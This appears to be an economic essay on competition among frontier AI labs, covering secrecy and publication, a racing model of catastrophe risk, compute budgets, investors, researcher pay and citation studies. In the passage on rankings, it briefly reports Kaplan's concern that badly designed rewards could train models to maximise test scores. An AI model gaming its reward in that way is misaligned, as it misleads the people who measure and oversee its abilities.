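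A laboratory could try to prevent copying by keeping its best research models to itself. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about this in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government.

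Participants who expected laboratories to keep their best research models secret most often said that a public release would help competitors. Ten people mentioned limited compute, since chips that serve customers cannot also run research. However, ten pointed out that laboratories need revenue and investors, which favours release. One start-up founder thought people overestimate the chance of secrecy because "holding a model back is expensive". Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the exact proportions mean little, but the reasons are more useful. A laboratory with enough money can keep a model private for longer, whereas one that needs customers may have to sell its best research tool to the public, including its competitors.

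### A model in which sharing slows the race

Copying weakens the incentive to do research, which may be an advantage if faster progress is dangerous. The economist Li Gan examines this possibility with a mathematical model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

The model has three laboratories and covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to use for making models more capable. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers, though the model does not include income from them. A catastrophe caused by any laboratory would destroy the value of all three laboratories' stakes. Slower progress usually reduces this danger by giving safety research more time.

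If there is no catastrophe, one laboratory wins a large commercial prize. If three laboratories are level, each has a one in three chance of winning it. A laboratory a year ahead of the other two has a 55 per cent chance.

Gan works out how much safer an extra month of delay must make the world before a laboratory will accept it. The measure is cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. For a racing laboratory, the required reduction is

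N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the answer is about 8.3 per cent.

A laboratory that arrives a month sooner gains 0.25 per cent from getting its money earlier and 2.5 per cent from a better chance of the prize, or 2.75 per cent in total. But it counts only a third of the danger it adds, because the other two laboratories bear the rest. It therefore thinks an extra month of delay worthwhile only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least 8.25 per cent, three times its gain. If all three slowed down together, none would lose ground, and a reduction of 0.25 per cent would be enough.

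In the main version of the model, the racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A rule binding all of them would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions from a published scenario, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that laboratories choose to race at that speed. The results follow from the scenario and are not forecasts. If the assumed danger is 25 per cent instead, the rule cuts it to about 4 per cent.

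If every laboratory publishes its findings immediately, all three work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead and hurrying no longer improves anyone's chance of the prize. Each laboratory's research also moves all three forward together, so each laboratory weighs the whole danger against the whole benefit of arriving sooner. The required reduction falls from 8.3 per cent to 0.25 per cent, the same as under the common rule, without a regulator having to set the pace.

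Immediate copying is the extreme case of the problem Teece described. In the invented example, an inventor whose rivals copy immediately expects to lose $120 million, so it would not start the project. In Gan's model, laboratories still do a little research because they all benefit when advanced AI arrives, but none has a reason to do it faster than the others.

People often worry that publishing speeds up every laboratory, because laboratories avoid repeating each other's work. Gan's model leaves this effect out by counting the average of the laboratories' published research, not the total. With perfect sharing, the omission may not matter much, since laboratories that wanted slower progress could do less research. With partial sharing, the omission matters more, because publication could speed up rivals that still have private projects and want to win.

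If three laboratories published most of their results but each kept one promising project secret, they would again have a reason to hurry, because a secret project could give its laboratory a head start. Gan also warns that foreign competitors, which the model does not include, would read anything published. Outside monitoring of how much compute a laboratory devotes to safety is a different policy, since it makes no discoveries public.

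Delaying publication has a similar effect to partial secrecy. With Gan's figures, a six-month head start would raise a laboratory's chance of beating two equally matched rivals from 33 per cent to about 44 per cent. DeepMind's reported embargo on some papers is also six months.

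## How money, computing power and publicity affect who leads

Rivals usually match an advance in AI within months, but the laboratory that made it can keep the resulting money and fame for much longer. These advantages may build on themselves. A successful launch or a famous founder attracts investors and customers, whose money pays for computing power and researchers. These lead to better models, which bring more attention. If every step worked reliably, the first laboratory to become famous would keep pulling ahead.

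In 1968, the American sociologist Robert Merton described a similar process among scientists. He called it the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which people who have plenty receive more. When two scientists make the same discovery independently, or write a paper together, the more famous one tends to get most of the credit. That credit can bring better jobs, equipment and students, so a small early difference in reputation can become a large difference in output.

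Under the Matthew effect, when two laboratories do equally good work, the better-known one attracts more money, staff or praise. A rich laboratory's success is not enough to show this effect in AI, because the laboratory may have used more chips to build a better model, and customers may be paying for that quality.

The closest thing to such a comparison comes from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT while Anthropic kept its own chatbot private. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent just over 40 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's fame probably explains part of that gap, but OpenAI was also older, already had Microsoft's money, and had given the public a useful product when Anthropic had not.

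Neolabs are better evidence that reputation alone can attract money, since investors gave SSI billions of dollars before it had shown the public any results. This may be reasonable, because investors who cannot inspect secret research must rely mostly on the founders' earlier work.

### Investors who are also suppliers

Some investors expect to get part of their money back by selling to the companies they fund. Nvidia has invested in SSI and Thinking Machines, and sells the chips they will use. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic computing power, resell Claude and compete with the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

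Suppose a chip maker invests $1 billion in a start-up, which spends all of it on chips that cost $400 million to make. If the start-up fails, the chip maker loses $400 million, whereas an ordinary investor would lose $1 billion. The chip maker can therefore afford to back weaker start-ups.

This discount disappears when chips are scarce, because the chip maker could have sold the same chips to another buyer for $1 billion. It then needs another reason to invest, such as a possible gain on the shares or the chance to gain more customers. Google and Amazon design their own chips, so Nvidia has good reason to want other large buyers.

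When a chip maker invests in a start-up that spends the money on the chip maker's products, demand for AI can look stronger than it is, because the same billion dollars counts as investment in the start-up and as sales for the chip maker. If the start-up never finds customers, its orders stop when the investment runs out.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly twice its compute bill. Mowshowitz notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so on balance it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money.

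Anthropic's suppliers benefit from its growth through rent for chips, fees for reselling Claude, and any gain on their Anthropic shares. According to figures from Tom's Hardware, partners' fees and marketing took about 19 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's revenue. Google was therefore making money from Claude while its own laboratory was struggling to catch up in coding.

DeepMind can rely on Google's profits for funding. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told Axios at Davos that he felt no "immediate pressure" to make hasty decisions about advertising. OpenAI was already testing advertisements and projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026.

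### Most compute does not go into finished models

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI used its compute in 2024 by combining press reports about OpenAI's total spending with its own estimates for each released model.

| Use of OpenAI's compute in 2024 | $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | 0.5 | 7% |
| Experiments and other research and development | 4.5 | 66% |
| Serving users | 1.8 | 26% |

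The largest training run was for GPT-4.5. Epoch assumed that it used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, with each chip rented at $1.50 to $3 an hour. For example, 60,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $346 million.

The totals are rough too. They come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of that year were projections. The totals also presumably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

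Even so, OpenAI clearly spent far more on working out what to train than on training it. Its researchers had to test ideas at different scales, generate data and train models that the company never released. A competitor that learns which ideas worked can skip some of this work.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) checks whether other companies had the same pattern, using figures that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed before going public in January 2026.

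| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share used for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

If followers can skip experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of their budgets. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai mostly doesn't. MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent without its Hailuo models, whose training cost Epoch could estimate only very roughly. Three companies are too few to establish whether the prediction holds.

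### Algorithms, and the compute needed to find them

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pretraining (lower is better). Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). That limit is only two to ten times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains.

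The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the statement could be true even if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

A company can still need a lot of compute even if its training runs are small. By Denain and Wu's formula, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $190 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour and works at 30 per cent of its top speed. That is about 3 per cent of the minimum that Anthropic spent on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Reinforcement learning would raise the cost because it uses chips less efficiently, but the budget would still cover many such runs. Much of the rest probably went on finding the methods that made runs of this size sufficient.

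IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models. The figures show how valuable a new method can be. The test scores come from Anthropic's internal index, which combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Test score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
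| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four models at predicting text and was very expensive to train. The reasoning models o1 and o3 beat it on the tests, although their pretraining loss was about the same as GPT-4o's. Epoch assumed that the additional training for OpenAI's reasoning models used between 1 and 30 per cent as much compute as training their base models. The tests were run under different settings, so small differences in score mean little, but the 12-point gap between o3 and GPT-4.5 is large for this table.

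GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, but Epoch expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more. A company that finds a better method usually has good reason to scale that up too.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki attributes most of a steep improvement in pretraining during 2026 to long-term research combined with investment in compute, and a smaller part to help from AI. Crediting research and compute together is probably more accurate than saying that algorithms replace compute, since laboratories use so much of their compute to find algorithms.

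Anthropic has an interest in looking efficient because it has had less compute than OpenAI. But its disclosure that it trained most of the year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations could also bring it more regulation. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish wants rules for large developers to apply from 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, a change he expects to affect Anthropic more than most other companies.

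### What draws researchers, and the power it gives them

Companies need experienced researchers to use all this compute well, but such researchers are scarce. Curi reports that pay packages for the most sought-after have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Some packages also have favourable vesting schedules, which set when researchers fully own their shares. Epoch AI reports that Mark Zuckerberg hand-delivered soup to top researchers when Meta was recruiting in 2025.

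Shares in a private company are of limited use until employees can sell them, either in a sale the company arranges or after a stock-market listing. The prospect of a sale makes a fast-growing laboratory attractive to researchers. If the company's value quadruples, a researcher's $10 million in shares becomes $40 million, ignoring dilution from new shares. Google is already so large that its shares are unlikely to rise that fast, which puts DeepMind at a disadvantage. After a listing, shares do less to attract and keep staff, because newcomers have missed the early growth and long-serving employees can afford to leave.

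Access to compute can also attract researchers, because they often need a large experiment to convince others of an idea. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) cites research which found that papers from institutions with more graphics processors had higher acceptance rates and more citations. But the compute that matters to a researcher is their own share, as Jerry Tworek found at OpenAI.

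Researchers can also influence company policy because they are hard to replace. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had criticised. OpenAI also supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California. Employees told Curi that they had helped move the company away from resisting regulation.

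An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology. Political opposition to AI was also growing, and executives had begun to expect some regulation whatever their staff thought. The researchers probably had some influence, but it is hard to say how much. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, which suggests that this influence had limits.

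Dario Amodei tries to use recruitment to change other companies. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that some candidates will praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic. Other companies might then overestimate how much researchers care about it.

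According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule its Long-Term Benefit Trust. But employees with valuable shares lose money if a cautious policy slows the company's growth, which gives them a reason not to push too hard for one.

### Rankings and user numbers

It is harder to show that public rankings decide what laboratories work on. The clearest case is the version of Llama 4 that Meta tuned to please LMArena's voters. OpenAI declared a code red after Gemini 3 briefly topped a ranking, but Gemini also threatened ChatGPT's popularity, so OpenAI would have had reason to respond even without a ranking.

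Companies also choose which results to publicise. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a test released in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent that year, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 per cent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. Companies then stopped reporting their MMLU scores. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93 per cent without cheating. A company that wants to advertise progress then needs a harder test, and is tempted to improve whatever that test measures.

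Kaplan raised a similar problem with Pachocki's proposal that companies agree to limits based partly on pretraining loss. He cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. If the only limit were on pretraining, companies might use more reinforcement learning instead, and badly designed rewards could train models to maximise scores.

User numbers affect research more directly, because serving users takes compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that serving users took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, up from about a quarter in 2024, with research and development taking the other half. But ChatGPT's popularity also helped pay for more compute, and OpenAI's total compute spending grew so quickly that its research and development budget was still on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

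### Industry money and citations

Merton was writing about scientific credit, which researchers often measure by citations. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) studied 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They identified each paper's funding from its acknowledgements and focused on 2018 to 2022.

| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Average age of works cited, years |
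|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 4.79 |
| Other funders | 25,190 | 44 | 4.92 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 5.03 |

Papers with industry funding had about twice the median citations of papers with other funding. On average, their references were less than three months more recent, even compared with unfunded papers. They also cited one another about 2 percentage points more than average, which Gnewuch and Ruas describe as insularity, but the tendency to cite within the group was even stronger among unfunded papers and those with other funding.

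The study's most striking result is less reliable. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12 per cent of industry-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of unfunded ones. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each. A group of ten papers and a group of a hundred, all with ten citations each, both have an h-index of 10, but that is 100 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second. Unlike a median, the calculation therefore favours small groups, and industry-funded papers were the smallest group.

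The study also reports a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and says that funding accounts for 13.3 per cent of the variation. The correct figure is the square of the correlation, about 1.8 per cent.

None of this proves that industry money causes citations, because companies may fund people who already do influential work or subjects that are already popular. Some industry papers also introduce tools, such as PyTorch, that later researchers cite because they use them. Researchers could test for a Matthew effect by showing reviewers the same paper with and without a famous company's name on it.

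Funding may also influence which models scientists use. Trišović and Sivaloganathan examined 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025. Private funding was associated with more work that modified or built on AI models, and public funding with more use of open-weight models. Papers that acknowledged cloud credits from companies were less likely to use open-weight models. The credits may lead scientists to use closed models, or scientists who already prefer closed models may be more likely to apply for credits.

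Universities now build few of the leading models. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable models in 2024, up from about 60 per cent in 2023. Universities were still the largest source of the most highly cited papers.

### Rich companies that fell behind

Epoch estimated how much computing power each laboratory had at the end of 2025, measured as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The laboratories' ranking on these estimates doesn't match their ranking by how well they later did.

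| Laboratory | Compute in December 2025, millions of H100 equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

In mid-October 2026, Anthropic had the leading model on Artificial Analysis' index and Meta was joint second. Google took first place about two weeks later, so the order on any one day proves little. But those changes would be difficult to predict from how much compute each company had.

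An AI laboratory owned by a large technology company gets only part of that company's computing power. Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly three times as much as OpenAI was renting. But about half of Google's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, and DeepMind shared the rest with services such as recommendation systems. Meta also owned more compute than OpenAI rented, but in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its compute to choose posts and advertisements for its users.

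Companies can also leave compute idle, as xAI did at Colossus, or use it for the wrong product. OpenAI and Google put more of their effort into consumer chatbots, which helped Anthropic take the lead in coding with a much smaller budget than OpenAI's.

Money then increased Anthropic's advantage. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about threefold a year. Anthropic got ahead by choosing a good market early, and could then increase its compute spending faster than OpenAI, which it had overtaken.

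This kind of growth cannot continue forever. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20 per cent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as manufacturers could make chips and builders could finish data centres, however much money investors offered them.
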